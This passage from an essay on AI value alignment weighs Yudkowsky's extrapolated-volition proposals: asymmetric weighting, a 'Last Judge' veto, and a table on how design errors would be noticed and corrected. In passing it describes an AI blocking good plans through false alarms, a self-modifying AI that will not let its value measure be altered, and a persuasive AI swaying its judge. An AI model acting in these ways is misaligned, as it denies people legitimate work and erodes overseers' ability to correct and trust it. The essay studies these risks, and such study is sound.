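Yudkowsky proposed that a predicted "yes" should lose force much faster than a predicted "no" as distance, spread or muddle increases. He thought that an 80% chance that our distant future selves would greatly value cheesecake might not be a good reason to fill people's lives with it now, but would probably be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

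Yudkowsky gave no formula for such a rule, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the AI is 80% confident in a prediction. Suppose also that each step of distance halves the force of a "yes" but reduces the force of a "no" by only 10%, and that the AI acts when the force is at least 0.3.

| Steps of distance | Force of "yes" | Force of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
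| 6 | 0.01 | 0.43 |

The AI would act on a "yes" only at one step, but it would heed a "no" at all three distances.

Yudkowsky added that when the possible outcomes diverge too much, the AI should leave the question open rather than guess, and should call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way. If Nina's decision about her mother depends on which book she reads first, the AI shouldn't choose an order and act on the result.

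The rule makes sense if wrongly stopping something usually does less harm than wrongly starting it. But false alarms could still be a serious nuisance. Suppose an AI reviews 1,000 plans, 10 of which people would deeply regret on reflection. It objects to 9 of these and mistakenly objects to 5% of the rest. That makes about 59 objections, only 9 of them correct. This may be tolerable if the AI explains its objections and lets people decide. If it blocks the plans instead, people lose about 50 good ones, so blocking is worthwhile only if some of the 9 would have been disastrous.

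It can also be unclear what counts as a "no". The same action could be described as "don't let people die of old age", which sounds like a "no", or as "change human biology so that nobody ages", which sounds like a "yes". The AI needs a default course of events to compare its actions with, and somebody has to choose it.

In practice, the instruction not to guess works only if the AI recognizes when outcomes diverge. Current models seem to underestimate divergence, since simulated groups agreed too easily and most digital twins changed their views by similar amounts. An AI built on such simulations would rarely recognize that it ought to stop. Developers can at least test for this by comparing the divergence a model predicts with the divergence among people who actually deliberated.

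Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky no longer assumed that programmers should build in the weighting rule from the start. He feared that so much caution about "yes" could make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first procedure with a better one. Similarly, an AI that acts only on short extrapolations will help Fred get what he wants and warn him about some mistakes, but it won't act on improvements he would need years of thought to appreciate.

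### How errors would come to light

| Design | What the predictor must get right | How people would notice an error | How they could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned concept as the goal | Which concept is reflective endorsement | They probably wouldn't, because present-day raters share it | Replace the AI's goal, if they still can |
| Simulated deliberation | How people would deliberate on new questions | Real mini-publics disagree with the simulations | Record more deliberations and retrain the model |
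| Recorded reflection | How people's conclusions apply to similar cases, and how far the AI has influenced them | People object later, unless the AI has changed what they want | Ask people again and compare them with a control group |
| Short extrapolations, with more weight on "no" | What people would readily accept, and how uncertain that is | People disagree when the AI explains its prediction | Overrule the AI |

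Making a learned concept the goal looks like the most dangerous of these designs, because people would approve of its mistakes at first and might be unable to fix them later. Yudkowsky noted that a self-modifying AI that maximizes a fixed measure of value won't let anyone tamper with that measure. With short extrapolations, Fred can reject a bad prediction within seconds. Simulated deliberation and recorded reflection fall in between. Simulated deliberation has the advantage that developers can test it before it affects anyone, but they need real mini-publics to do so.

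The designs could also be combined. Recorded reflection could supply real cases for testing a simulation, and an AI could treat the simulation's predictions as reasons to warn people rather than as permission to act. Limiting the AI to warnings would reduce the harm from a bad prediction, but predictions about distant reflection would remain as hard to check.

Yudkowsky considered a further safeguard, a "Last Judge", a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome of CEV before the AI acted on it and either approve or veto it. The judge could not adjust the outcome, because someone could then keep making changes until it matched their own opinions rather than humanity's volition. After a veto, the programmers could try a different procedure, but he thought they should get about three attempts in all.

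A Last Judge would certainly notice a plan to turn the solar system into paperclips. Subtler errors would be harder to detect because the judge, like the raters in the 1,000 cases, has only present-day views to judge by. Yudkowsky points out that most American abolitionists in 1800 would have been disgusted by the interracial marriages of 2000. He expects that even a very good future would horrify us in some way. As with galaxy Joe, the judge couldn't tell from their own horror whether the extrapolation had gone wrong. The AI could explain its reasons, but a sufficiently persuasive AI might win the judge over whether or not the extrapolation was correct.
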